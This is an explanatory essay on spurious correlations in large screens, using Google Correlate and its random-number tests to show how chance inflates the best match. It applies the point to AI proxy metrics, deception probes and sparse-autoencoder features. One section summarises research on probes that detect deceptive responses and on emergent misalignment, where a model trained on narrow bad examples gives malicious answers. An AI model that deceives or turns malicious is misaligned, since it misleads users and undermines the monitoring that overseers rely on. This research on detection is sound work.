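# Chance Correlations in Large Screens: What Google Correlate Shows About Choosing Proxy Metrics, Probes and Safety Indicators for AI

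## What did Google Correlate do, and how does choosing an AI metric resemble it?

Google Correlate was an online tool that took a series of numbers from a user, compared it with the popularity of tens of millions of Google searches, and listed the searches that matched it best. Google ran it from May 2011 to December 2019. A health researcher could upload weekly flu cases and see which searches rose and fell with them, and an economist could do the same with unemployment. Some matches were informative, but others were absurd, because among so many searches a few will match almost any series by chance.

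People who evaluate AI systems now run searches of the same form. They often want to know something that is slow or costly to measure, such as whether a model is deceptive or how well it would do on an expensive test. So they look for a correlated signal that is easier to measure, and choose the one that fits best from dozens, thousands or millions of candidates. The more candidates they compare, the weaker the evidence from a good result in the best one. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. How much weaker the evidence gets depends on what is being compared and how much data there is.

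### How the tool worked

Correlate grew out of Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated current flu activity from what people typed into the search engine. Other researchers wanted to do the same for their own subjects, but the existing tools required them to enter a search term and then showed its history. In its launch post, Google (2011) described Correlate as "like Google Trends but in reverse", since the user entered a history and got matching search terms.

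The uploaded series is the target, the quantity one wants to know about, and each search query in the database is a candidate. A screen is a procedure that scores every candidate against the target and keeps the best, and Correlate was a very large one. *Google Correlate Whitepaper*, by its designers Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues (2011), presented it as a way to select queries without prior knowledge of the subject. This made Correlate attractive but also caused the trouble. A researcher who thinks up ten flu-related searches has a reason to test each one, whereas Correlate tested tens of millions of queries without a reason for any of them.

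The database held two kinds of series. A weekly series had more than 400 data points, one for each week. A geographic series had 51, one for each US state and one for Washington, D.C. A state's value was the query's share of all searches made there, so California did not rank first for every query just because it is large.

Google then standardised each series: it subtracted the mean and rescaled the result to a variance of 1. After this step a rare query and a common one can be laid over each other, and only the shape of the ups and downs matters. It also makes the measure of fit easy to write down. The Pearson correlation, r, is a number from -1 to 1 saying how closely two series follow a straight-line relation. For two standardised series x and y with n points each, it is the average of their products:

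r = (1/n) Σ xᵢyᵢ

If both series tend to be above their means in the same weeks, the products are mostly positive and r is close to 1. If one tends to be high when the other is low, r is negative. If there is no straight-line relation, r is near 0.

Computing r against tens of millions of series for every visitor would have been slow. The designers turned the problem into one of distance. Treat each series as a point in a space with n dimensions; the squared distance between two standardised series is then

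Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² = n + n − 2nr = 2n(1 − r)

so the series with the highest correlation is also the nearest one, and the task becomes a search for nearest neighbours, for which computer scientists have fast approximate methods. Correlate used one of these to find the likely nearest series, then computed exact correlations for the top 1,000 and put them in order. The method, called asymmetric hashing, returned results in under 200 milliseconds. Vanderkam and Schonberger (2013), in *Nearest Neighbor Search in Google Correlate*, measured it at ten times the speed of an exhaustive search, with 97% of the true best matches recovered. The speed-up fell to four times when the user left a stretch of the series out of the matching in order to test the result on it later.

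The correlations on the list were exact, so the approximation did not produce the absurd matches. A silly query at the top really had moved with the target over that period.

Users saw a list of queries in descending order of r. In *Google Correlate(TM)*, a guide for new users, Hai-Jew notes that the tool showed only positive correlations, with r of at least 0.6. To find searches that fell when the target rose, users multiplied the data by -1 and uploaded it again. The tool left out misspelled and pornographic queries, and rare ones seldom appeared. For the search term "educational technology", the best weekly match was "education research", at r = 0.97, and the best match across states was "respect for".

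Google added 49 more countries within the first year. In 2019, it announced on the site that the tool would shut down on 15 December "as a result of low usage" (quoted in Memon, Razak and Weber, 2020, *Lifestyle Disease Surveillance Using Population Search Behavior*). Flu Trends had already closed in 2015, after overestimating flu epidemics.

### Google's own tests

In the white paper, Mohebbi and colleagues ran two tests of whether the top-ranked queries were useful. The first asked whether Correlate could reproduce Flu Trends. They built a flu model from the 100 best-matching queries and checked it on held-out data, which had not been used to choose the queries or fit the model. They measured fit with R², the square of the correlation, which can be read as the share of the target's variation that a straight-line relation accounts for. Averaged over nine US regions, the model's held-out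 R² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for Flu Trends.

This is a good result, and testing on held-out data makes it much more persuasive than a high correlation on the original weeks would have been. But flu is a favourable case. People with flu do search for it, so the database contained real matches. The test does not show what happens when nothing in the database is truly connected with the target. Flu Trends was also itself built by screening search queries, so the test compares one automated search with another.

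The other test came closer to that question. Its target was the rate at which American homeowners refinanced their mortgages, and the forecasts covered 31 weeks. One model used only queries that mention refinancing, while another used all 100 top matches, whatever their subject. In the reported results, the restricted model cut forecast error by 7.04% and the unrestricted one raised it by 9.12%. Requiring the queries to relate to the subject, which takes only a little prior knowledge, probably removed the chance matches and left the useful ones.

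Mohebbi and colleagues also write that error fell in both models, which contradicts the rise of 9.12%. If the text is wrong, the natural reading is correct. If the figure has the wrong sign, the unrestricted list did better than the restricted one and the lesson is reversed. Thirty-one weeks is also a short period for comparing two models whose errors differ by some percentage points. Meaning may well be a useful filter, but that claim needs better evidence than this.

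### Sense and nonsense on the same list

Google's favourite example was "ribosome", the part of a cell that makes proteins. Entering it as a target brought up other biology terms, such as "mitochondria", although the procedure compared only search patterns and used no information about biology. Interest in the subject drops every summer and has ups and downs distinctive enough that, out of millions of series, the closest matches were terms taught in the same school lessons. Google offered this explanation as a guess and warned that correlation is not causation. The guess is plausible, and here the ranking did find something meaningful, because the searches go together when teachers cover the topics together.

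Medical data gave similar results. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published matches for its own records of patients' diagnoses. With only three years of weekly data, the series for nosebleeds matched searches for "bloody snot" and "blood in snot". More interestingly, it also matched searches about static electricity and dry skin, which suggest dry air as a common cause. Mohebbi (2012), in *Google Correlate expands to 49 additional countries*, concluded that researchers could use the tool to generate hypotheses. A false match used that way wastes someone's afternoon, but it does more harm when it goes straight into a forecast.

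Memon and colleagues wanted to use searches to forecast rates of obesity, diabetes and exercise, so they gave Correlate the state-by-state figures for 2015. For obesity, the top ten results included "dresses plus size" and "lose 100 pounds", but also "sims 3 games", which refers to a computer game. For diabetes, the tool returned "sugar level", but also "sell avon" and "medicine for dogs". They removed the nonsensical terms by hand. They point out that they would have had trouble thinking of "dresses plus size" without the tool, and this is the real argument for large screens. However, the same procedure returns both useful and nonsensical surprises, with similar scores.

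Google Correlate's top match was sometimes meaningless. In *Nowcasting and Forecasting the Monthly Food Stamps Data in the US* (2014), the search term that best matched the food-stamp data was "pci express slot", a connector inside a desktop computer. The study used the term as a falsification test, a deliberately meaningless predictor to compare with the sensible ones.

The target also didn't have to be a measurement of anything. Users could draw a curve with the mouse and search for matches. Hai-Jew drew a line with a spike around 2006 and got "ruby rails", which refers to a tool for building websites. Richman and Roberts (2023), in *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data*, uploaded random numbers, and Correlate still found strong matches.

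### Three choices of the same kind in AI evaluation

A proxy metric is a cheaper or earlier measurement used in place of the target. Developers of language models need proxies because they must often choose between models before they can test them properly. The tests may require human experts or special software, and a half-trained model may fail every question, which makes its score uninformative. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models read worked solutions to hard problems and recorded how well each model predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word). They scored the predictions with ten statistics, such as how often the right token was among the model's top guesses or how uncertain the model was. They combined each statistic with eight weightings, some of which gave extra weight to rare or difficult tokens,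 for a total of 80 candidate metrics. The target was accuracy on six demanding benchmarks. For each candidate, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks, to measure how closely its ordering of 18 models matched the benchmark's.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as deception, from a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes by feeding a model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive, and fitting the classifier to tell the two apart. This method requires choosing how to word the instructions, which facts to use, which layer to read and which tokens to average over. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes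 with different combinations of these settings, mainly to learn which setting matters most, and scored each on a validation set of 150 responses, half of them deceptive. They then fixed the other settings, varied the instructions, and used the validation responses to pick the best all-round probe. The data points here are responses, which are far easier to obtain than models.

The largest screens are of a model's internal features. Single activations are hard to interpret, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is called an SAE latent, and it often corresponds to a theme that a person can recognise. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE at OpenAI to study why a model trained on a narrow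 set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repair, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts had risen after the bad training, and kept 1,000. This is still a screen, although the score is a rise in activation rather than a correlation. They then added each latent's direction to the model's activations to see whether its behaviour became worse, a test for which Correlate had no equivalent, and identified the 10 latents that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

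These screens range from 80 candidates to 2.1 million, and their data range from 18 models to 150 responses. Anyone using Correlate could see that "pci express slot" has nothing to do with food stamps, but hardly anyone can tell by looking whether a token statistic under one of eight weightings, or a probe that reads one layer and not another, is a meaningful match or a chance one. People choosing an AI metric therefore have to rely almost entirely on the score, which is what the screen selected for.

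## How strong a match does chance alone put at the top of the list?

Even if none of the candidates is related to the target, the best of them will show some correlation with it, often a high one. Its size depends on the number of candidates, N, and the number of observations in each series, n. With ten million unrelated candidates and one value for each state and Washington, D.C., the best match typically has an r of about 0.66. With 4,000 observations instead, the r falls to about 0.08. A top score therefore means little without the r that chance alone would produce for the same N and n. The calculation is short and starts from a simple case, in which the candidates are independent of one another and so are the observations.

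### From one candidate to the best of N

Two unrelated series rarely have a correlation of exactly zero. Over a limited number of observations they happen to rise and fall together a little, or to move in opposite directions a little. To find out how often one unrelated candidate reaches a given r, statisticians convert r into another number:

t = r √((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

If the target's values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), t follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which is also a bell curve but has heavier tails when n is small. We subtract 2 because a straight line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. This curve gives the null distribution, the spread of scores expected if no candidate were related to the target.

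Let p(c) be the probability that one unrelated candidate scores above some value c. It stays at or below c with probability 1 − p(c), and N independent candidates all stay there with probability (1 − p(c))^N. So the probability that the best of them exceeds c is

1 − (1 − p(c))^N

Suppose an evaluator has 18 models and is impressed by correlations above 0.5. For r = 0.5 and n = 18, t is 2.31, and an unrelated metric has a 1.7% chance of exceeding this threshold. If the evaluator tries 80 independent, unrelated metrics, the probability that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.983^80, or about 75%. The evaluator should therefore expect the best of the 80 to correlate above 0.5 by chance, even though this would be surprising for a single metric chosen in advance.

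### Why the number of observations matters more

When n is large, the r of an unrelated candidate is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The accidental agreements and disagreements cancel out as observations accumulate, at the usual rate for averages. The probability that r exceeds c then shrinks roughly like e^(−nc²/2), so about N e^(−nc²/2) of the N candidates will exceed c. The best candidate sits near the point where this number falls to one. Setting it equal to one and solving for c gives

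c ≈ √(2 ln N / n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. N enters through a logarithm because the tail of the bell curve falls so steeply that a small increase in c offsets a large increase in the number of candidates. Multiplying N by ten always adds only 2.3 to ln N. The number of observations divides the expression under the root, so four times as many observations cut the chance maximum in half. By this formula, doubling the observations lowers the chance maximum as much as cutting the number of candidates from ten million to about 3,200.

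The formula breaks down when n is small. For ten million candidates and 18 observations it gives 1.34, which is impossible for a correlation. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived a version that works for any n from three upwards:

√(1 − N^(−2/(n − 2)))

This stays below 1 and approaches the square-root formula when n is large compared with ln N. When N is large, the strongest chance correlation of either sign is unlikely to exceed this upper bound by much. The bound requires a normally distributed target and independent observations, but it holds for any distribution of the candidates and any amount of overlap among them.

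The proof uses the same geometry as Correlate's search, in which each series is a point and the best match is the nearest one. After standardisation, all the points lie on a sphere, and the correlation between two series is the cosine of the angle between them. The strongest chance match therefore depends on how close a random new point lands to the nearest of N existing ones, which depends on how crowded the sphere is. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) likewise treats the largest chance correlation as a question about the smallest angle.

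Zhang counts orthants, the regions into which the signs of the coordinates divide a space. A plane has four, and each added dimension doubles the number. Series with 18 observations lie in 17 dimensions once their means are subtracted, which gives 131,072 orthants. Ten million candidates average about 76 per orthant, so any target has close neighbours. With 400 observations there are 2^399 orthants, and almost all of them are empty.

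The table gives the median correlation of the best candidate when only chance is at work, calculated from the t distribution. The best candidate exceeds this value half the time. Only positive correlations count, as on Correlate's list.

| Independent candidates | 18 observations | 51 observations | 400 observations | 4,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
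| 100,000 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 10 million | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The strongest chance correlation is 0.55 when 80 candidates are compared across 18 models, but only 0.26 when ten million are compared across 400 weeks. Adding observations can lower this maximum more than cutting candidates. With state data, cutting ten million candidates to 1,000 lowers it from 0.66 to 0.44, while keeping them all and finding 400 independent observations lowers it to 0.26. In a small screen, an evaluator can bring 0.55 down to 0.33 by testing 51 models instead of 18, or by cutting the list of metrics from 80 to about seven. Models are expensive, though, so cutting the list may still be the only affordable choice.

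The table also shows that Correlate's cut-off of r = 0.6 gave little protection against chance matches. With 51 observations, about 16 out of ten million independent, unrelated candidates would pass it. With 400 independent weeks, practically none would, but real weeks resemble their neighbours, so 400 of them carry less information than 400 independent ones.

If strong negative correlations also count as successes, the search effectively has twice as many candidates. This raises the maximum chance correlation only from 0.66 to 0.67 for ten million candidates and 51 observations, but from 0.55 to 0.60 for 80 candidates and 18 models.

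### Must a large enough database contain false patterns?

*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) makes a well-known argument that big data is certain to contain false correlations. The paper argues against the idea that, with enough data, correlation can replace scientific theory. It relies on Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics that studies when order becomes unavoidable. In the standard example, any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers.

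Van der Waerden proved a similar theorem about strings of digits. Any string of nine 0s and 1s contains three equal digits that are evenly spaced, for instance in places 1, 5 and 9. In general, for any number of symbols and any length of pattern, every long enough string contains such a pattern. Ramsey's theorem extends this to relations among the members of any large enough set. These theorems hold for all data above a certain size, including data from coin tosses. Calude and Longo conclude that a large enough database must contain regularities that only its size explains.

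The theorems are correct, but an analyst can't use them to check whether a particular database is large enough, because they prove only that a threshold exists and the known upper bounds on it are far too big to use. The best bound that Calude and Longo cite for strings of 0s and 1s is 2^(2^(2^(2^(2^(k + 9))))), where k is the length of the pattern, a run of evenly spaced equal digits. For k = 3 the true threshold is nine digits, while the bound is too large to write out. Such patterns are also not correlations with a chosen target, so the theorems can't be used to predict whether some search query will match food-stamp data at r = 0.9.

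They also make a stronger claim, that most correlations in big data are spurious, by which they mean that the correlations appear in a randomly generated database. They support this by counting strings. Most long strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and mathematicians call such strings algorithmically random. For example, fewer than one in 10^82 strings of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6%. But this count covers all possible strings, and real databases are not drawn at random from those. Records of flu searches have a lot of structure because people with flu produce them.

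The main problem with applying this argument to choosing proxies is that it treats the size of a database as one quantity. Calude and Longo write that "too much information tends to behave like very little information". That fairly describes adding candidates, but adding observations has the opposite effect, as each row of the table shows.

### Combinations of candidates fit noise even better

So far the analyst has kept only the best match. Often the analyst combines several, as Google did when it built a flu model from 100 queries, and this lets chance produce an even closer fit. Once one candidate has matched part of the target, the analyst can look for another that matches what is left over. If the target is noise, so is the remainder, and one of the N candidates will again match it closely by chance. The analyst also chooses each candidate's weight, which improves the fit further.

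Fan, Han and Liu (2014), in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, demonstrated the effect in 1,000 simulated data sets, with 60 observations of a random target and either 800 or 6,400 variables unrelated to it. By the t distribution, the best single variable should typically reach an absolute correlation of about 0.42 with 800 variables and 0.48 with 6,400. The best combination of four variables fitted much better, and with 6,400 to choose from, they call it practically indistinguishable from the target. In a genetic study, four irrelevant genes could therefore be selected in place of one that causes a disease.

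*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) works out the distribution of the maximum spurious correlation, which is the highest correlation that any weighted combination of s candidates out of N can reach with a target unrelated to all of them. For independent candidates and a large sample size n, n times the square of this correlation behaves like the sum of the s largest squares among N independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

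With s = 1, the largest square is close to 2 ln N, which gives the earlier formula. With a larger s, each extra candidate adds the next-largest square, and when N is large the top few squares are nearly equal. The best four candidates combined therefore reach almost twice (√4 times) the correlation of the best one. For ten million candidates and 400 observations, the best single match has an absolute correlation of about 0.27, and the best four combined reach about 0.5.

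In practice candidates overlap, and the distribution depends on how they do. Fan, Shao and Zhou handle this with a bootstrap, a method that estimates a distribution by simulating it from the data. In essence, the analyst keeps the candidates' data unchanged, which preserves all the overlaps between them, and replaces the target with random numbers. The computer then searches for the combination of s candidates that best fits these numbers and records the correlation. Repeating this about a thousand times gives a distribution of the best fits to noise, and its 90th or 95th percentile serves as an upper limit. A real fit below that limit is no better than what the same search could have found in noise.

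The bootstrap was fairly accurate in simulations with 2,000 candidates and 400 to 1,200 observations. On average, between 3.8% and 5.7% of the bootstrap values lay above the true 5% limit, which was established by brute force.

Their main example uses gene activity in 90 people. They took one gene linked to nicotine addiction as the target and 47,292 other measurements of gene activity as candidates. The LASSO, a standard method for choosing a few predictors out of many, picked 25. Their combined prediction had a correlation of 0.92 with the target, but the bootstrap showed that the best 25 out of 47,292 typically reach 0.995 with a target of random numbers. The fit rose above the 90% limit only when they cut the selection to three predictors, and then only slightly, at 0.70 compared with a limit of 0.69.

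This doesn't prove that the other 22 measurements are unrelated to the gene. The limit describes the best combination that exists, but the LASSO doesn't check every combination, so its fit can fall below the limit even when there is a real relation. Fan, Shao and Zhou measured how often this happens, using simulated targets that depended on four of 400 candidates. With 100 observations, the fit stayed below the limit in 40% to 70% of the data sets, depending on how strongly the candidates overlapped. With 160 observations, it did so in 2.5% to 19.5%. A fit above the limit is therefore informative, but a fit below it may only mean that there were too few observations.

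Pearson's r suits a target measured on a scale, but many targets in AI evaluation are yes-or-no labels, such as whether a response is deceptive. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (Fan and Zhou, 2015) extends the method to such labels by replacing the correlation with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observed labels are under the fitted model than under a model with no predictors. The paper applies it to 246 children's cancer cases, where the label was whether the child survived three years without a relapse or other event. The LASSO chose 40 of 10,707 genes, but these fitted the labels no better than chance could. The largest selection that did beat chance had 17 genes. The problem remained despite more data points than in the first example and a different measure of fit.

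### When candidates overlap

The table assumes independent candidates, but real ones are often near-copies. Searches for "flu symptoms" and "symptoms of flu" rise and fall together, as do two metrics that differ only in how they weight the same tokens. If one of them doesn't match the target by chance, the other probably won't either, so the pair counts as fewer than two independent candidates. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates whose best chance match would be as strong as that of the actual candidates. It is N if the actual candidates are all independent and 1 if they are all identical. It need not be a whole number, and *Fractal Characterizations of MAX Statistical Distribution in Genetic Association Studies* (2009) mentions a case with 1.5 effective tests.

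To calculate it, one runs the formula for the best of N backwards. Let α be the probability that the best of the overlapping candidates exceeds c when none of them is related to the target. Then

effective number = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − p(c))

*Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) uses this definition and estimates the per-test probability by randomly shuffling the labels many times. Shuffling breaks any real link between the candidates and the target but keeps the overlaps among the candidates. Suppose an evaluator shuffles the benchmark scores of 18 models and finds that the best of 80 metrics exceeds 0.5 in 30% of the shuffles. A single unrelated metric does so 1.7% of the time, so the effective number is ln(0.7)/ln(0.983), or about 20. This number rises somewhat with the chosen threshold c, because two similar candidates may often pass a low threshold together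 but seldom an extreme one.

Shuffling takes a lot of computing when there are many candidates, so geneticists have devised shortcuts. Most start from the table of correlations between the candidates and split it into principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the candidates ordered by how much of the total variation each accounts for. One component accounts for all the variation if the candidates are identical, and every component accounts for an equal share if they are uncorrelated. One common shortcut counts the components needed to reach a fixed share of the variation. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* sets that share at 90% for a group of "clocks" that estimate biological age from overlapping sites on the DNA.

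The shortcuts give different results. *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on the effective number of independent tests?* (2016) compares four of them on 1,000 tests with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair. One gives 990 effective tests, another, which counts the components needed to explain 99.5% of the variation, gives 995, and the lowest of the four gives about 900. These differences barely affect the chance maximum, because the logarithms of 900 and 995 differ by less than 2%.

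Counting components, unlike shuffling, can badly underestimate the chance maximum when there are more candidates than observations. Series with 51 observations have at most 50 components, no matter how many series there are. An analyst who applied the shortcut to ten million independent series of state data would get an effective number of at most 50, and so expect a chance maximum of about 0.31 instead of 0.66.

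Overlap between candidates matters less in a large screen than in a small one. Fan, Shao and Zhou simulated 1,000 candidates, 500 of which had correlations of 0.8 with one another, and found that the maximum spurious correlation changed little compared with 1,000 independent ones. It changed little because the maximum depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Even if those 500 counted as one, leaving 501 in total, the square-root formula gives a maximum only 5% lower. If Correlate's ten million series had been equivalent to only 100,000 independent ones, the typical chance match across 51 observations would still have been 0.57. But if the 80 metrics compared across 18 models were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the typical chance maximum would fall from 0.55 to 0.37.

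## What happened when random numbers were fed to Google Correlate?

Google Correlate found strong matches for some kinds of random numbers more often than for others. For random series that drifted from week to week, the best match had an average correlation of 0.87. For random values drawn from a bell curve and assigned to states, it found a correlation above 0.6 less than a third of the time. Much of the difference comes from how much independent information a series holds, which can be far less than its length suggests.

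### Six kinds of random target

Shortly before the tool closed, Richman and Roberts collected the data for *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data*. They generated about 500 random series of each of six kinds, uploaded them to Correlate and recorded the matches. A random series has no connection with anything people search for, so every match was spurious. Collections of odd real-world correlations lack this guarantee, because some of the pairs may share a cause. Loneliness, for example, could drive spending on both pets and alcohol.

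Richman and Roberts generated four kinds of random series with one value for each of the 50 states. In the uniform kind, every value within a range was equally likely. The normal kind followed a bell curve, and the gamma kind had mostly small values and a few large ones. For the fourth kind, they started with uniform values, mixed each state's value with the average of its neighbours in a ratio of 80 to 20, and repeated the mixing. This gave neighbouring states similar values, as they often have in real data.

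The other two kinds were weekly series of 630 values, from January 2004 to January 2016. One was a random walk, in which each week's value was the previous week's plus a new random step. In the other, each value was the sum of the 53 most recent random draws, with one new draw each week. Such a series also wanders, but it keeps returning to its mean.

Uniform targets were the hardest to match, with 22% having a search term that correlated above 0.6. The share was under a third for normal targets, 68% for those with similar neighbours and 97% for gamma targets, whose best match averaged 0.71. Of the random walks, 99% had a match above 0.6, and the highest correlation in the experiment, 0.98, was between a random walk and a search term. The weekly series that returned to their mean fell between the uniform and gamma targets.

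Richman and Roberts also give the 95th percentile of the best match's correlation, which only 5% of random targets exceeded. It was 0.64 for uniform targets, 0.66 for normal ones, 0.82 for gamma ones and 0.97 for random walks. They suggest using these values as thresholds, so that a match is considered unlikely to be due to chance only if its correlation exceeds the value for targets of the same kind. A correlation of 0.8 would then be strong evidence against chance if the target is state data that follow a bell curve, but practically no evidence if it is a random walk.

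Google Correlate didn't report matches below 0.6, so the averages leave out targets whose best match was lower. This excluded 78% of the uniform targets, and the average of 0.626 for the other 22% overstates what a typical uniform target would get. The cut-off excluded only 3% of gamma targets and 1% of random walks, so it barely affects their averages. It doesn't affect the 95th percentiles at all, as Richman and Roberts pointed out to a reviewer.

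The gamma targets probably matched search terms so closely because a few states have much higher values than the rest. In a typical set of 50 such values, the largest lies about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. A search term that is popular in the three highest states and equally rare everywhere else would have a correlation of about 0.67 with such a set, although it reflects none of the differences among the other 47 states. Many of the tens of millions of searches are popular in only a few states.

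One random walk correlated at 0.935 or higher with 90 search terms, many of them about pregnancy. Searches on one subject rise and fall together, so when one of them matches a target by chance, the others do too. A common theme is therefore weaker evidence of a real connection than it looks, and someone who didn't know this list came from random numbers could easily have been misled by it.

### How many independent queries did the database hold?

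The results for normal targets can be used to estimate the effective number of candidates in Correlate's state data, which Richman and Roberts don't do. If the target's values are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the t distribution gives exact probabilities for its chance correlation with any given candidate, whatever the distribution of the candidate's values. This holds because a standardised normal target is equally likely to point in any direction, and so is equally likely to land close to any candidate.

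With 50 states, r = 0.60 corresponds to t = 5.20, and one unrelated candidate exceeds it with a probability of 2.1 in a million. For r = 0.66, t is 6.09 and the probability is 9.2 in 100 million. These probabilities and the published rates go into the formula for the effective number, ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − p(c)), where α is the share of targets whose best match exceeded c:

- At 0.60, α was at most one third: 0.405 / 0.0000021 ≈ 190,000.
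- At 0.66, α was 5%: 0.051 / 0.000000092 ≈ 560,000.

The first figure is an upper limit, since the share was below a third. The second could be off by up to a third because 0.66 is rounded. The two needn't agree exactly, because the effective number tends to rise with the threshold. The database therefore behaved roughly like 200,000 to 700,000 independent queries, although it held tens of millions.

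More than two thirds of the normal targets had no match above 0.6, though practically all of them would have had one with ten million independent queries. Differences in searches between states probably depend on relatively few factors, such as climate, language, age and the share of people living in cities, so a great many queries have nearly the same pattern across states.

This overlap did little to make the tool safer, since it lowers the typical chance match only to about 0.6. The estimate applies only to the state data, because neither kind of weekly target was made up of independent draws.

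### Why random walks match so easily

If the 630 weeks had been independent, the best of ten million unrelated queries would have reached an r of only about 0.21, but the random walks averaged 0.87. In a random walk, each value is almost the same as the one before, so each new week adds little information. The series consists of a few long rises and falls, and many search terms rose and fell at roughly the same times.

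Statisticians have known about this since 1926, when Udny Yule wrote about "nonsense-correlations" between time series. Econometricians took up the problem after *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (Granger and Newbold, 1974) simulated it. Granger and Newbold generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each with 50 values, and applied the usual test for a relation to each pair. At the 5% level, the test should have given about five false alarms, but it gave about 75. They estimated that a valid test would require t to exceed 11.2 instead of 2.0, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 instead of 0.28. These thresholds are for a single candidate chosen in advance, without any screening.

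The effective sample size expresses how much information is left. It is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information as the actual, dependent ones. Let φ be the correlation between one value of the target and the next, and φ* the same for the candidate. Granger and Newbold cite a formula by the statistician Maurice Kendall for the variance of r between two unrelated series of length n whose dependence passes only from each value to the next:

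variance of r = (1/n) × (1 + φφ*)/(1 − φφ*)

For independent observations the variance is 1/n, so the effective sample size is

n (1 − φφ*)/(1 + φφ*)

The 630 weeks are equivalent to 378 independent weeks if φ and φ* are both 0.5, to 66 if both are 0.9, and to only about six if both are 0.99.

Only the product of φ and φ* matters. If one series has no dependence between neighbouring values, the product is zero and all 630 weeks count, however much the other series drifts. The problem arises when both drift, as search terms and most economic data do. Mixing the values of neighbouring states had a similar effect, raising the share of targets with a match above 0.6 from 22% to 68%, presumably because people in neighbouring states also make similar searches.

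For a random walk, φ is 1 and the formula breaks down, so the simulations are a better guide. In them, the average R² between two independent walks was a little over a quarter, about what five independent observations would produce. Longer walks don't help, because a walk of 630 steps, once standardised, looks like a walk of 50 steps with finer detail. The chance correlations stay as large, but the usual test treats the extra steps as more data, so it gives even more false alarms. *Illustrating Spurious Regressions* (Giles, 2015) likewise reports that a larger sample makes the problem worse.

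More observations therefore lower the chance maximum only if they add independent information.

The figure of five fits typical chance correlations but is somewhat too low for extreme ones. Richman and Roberts also compared random series with one another, using a million pairs of each combination. The highest correlation for random walks was 0.98, about what ten independent observations would give. For normal state data it was 0.64, close to the 0.62 that the t distribution predicts.

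Granger and Newbold recommended comparing the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. The changes in a random walk are independent, and in their simulations the rate of false alarms for a single candidate fell from 76% to 8%. Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series* gives an example with annual data. US economic output per person accounts for 94% of the variation in American League baseball attendance, but the yearly change in output accounts for only 0.5% of the variation in the yearly change in attendance.

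Analysing changes instead of levels can hide a real relation that develops slowly, since short-term changes are often mostly measurement noise. Granger and Newbold therefore suggested analysing both and interpreting the results together. Correlate offered no good way to do this, because if a user uploaded weekly changes, the tool would compare them with the levels of the searches.

### Metrics that trend during training

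AI developers run into the same problem when they track metrics over a model's training. They save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can measure every candidate metric and the target on each one. Two hundred checkpoints are a smaller sample than they seem, because a model changes little from one to the next and most measures of its ability drift in one direction as training goes on.

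If neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.95 for both metric and target, then by Kendall's formula 200 checkpoints provide about as much information as ten independent observations. Among 80 metrics that are independent of each other and unrelated to the target, the highest correlation arising by chance would typically be about 0.17 with 200 independent observations, but about 0.7 with ten. A steady trend shared by metric and target would push the correlation higher.

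Saving checkpoints twice as often would hardly help, since neighbouring checkpoints would be even more alike. Separate training runs add more information. A developer can also check whether the metric predicts changes in the target between checkpoints far enough apart for real progress to exceed the noise.

Release dates cause the same problem. Benchmark scores have risen from one generation of models to the next, so anything else that rose over the same years will correlate with them. A long list of models in order of release may contain little more than one upward trend.

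### Irrelevant keywords as a placebo

Richman and Roberts replaced the target with random numbers. An analyst can instead keep the real target and replace the candidates with ones that should be irrelevant, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. A stock market study and a later test of its method show how this works.

 

*Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends* (Preis, Moat and Stanley, 2013) ranked 98 search terms, most of them related to finance, by how much money an investor could have made from them. Each week, the investor would bet on a fall in the Dow Jones index if searches for the term had risen above their recent average, and on a rise if they had dropped below it. Trading on the best term, "debt", with a three-week average would have earned 326% between January 2004 and February 2011, compared with 16% from holding the index.

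To rank the terms, Preis and colleagues averaged each term's returns over windows of one to six weeks and expressed the result in standard deviations of the returns from random trading. "Debt" scored 2.31, but "color" came second at 2.22, and "restaurant" was fourth. The average score over all 98 terms was 0.60, and their reported test implies a standard deviation of about 0.69 across the terms. "Debt" was therefore about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is where the highest of 98 independent draws from a normal distribution typically falls, so the ranking gives no evidence that "debt" was a better signal than the other terms.

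The positive average is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on picking the best strategy. But the test treated the 98 strategies as independent, although they all traded the same index in the same weeks, so it probably overstated the evidence.

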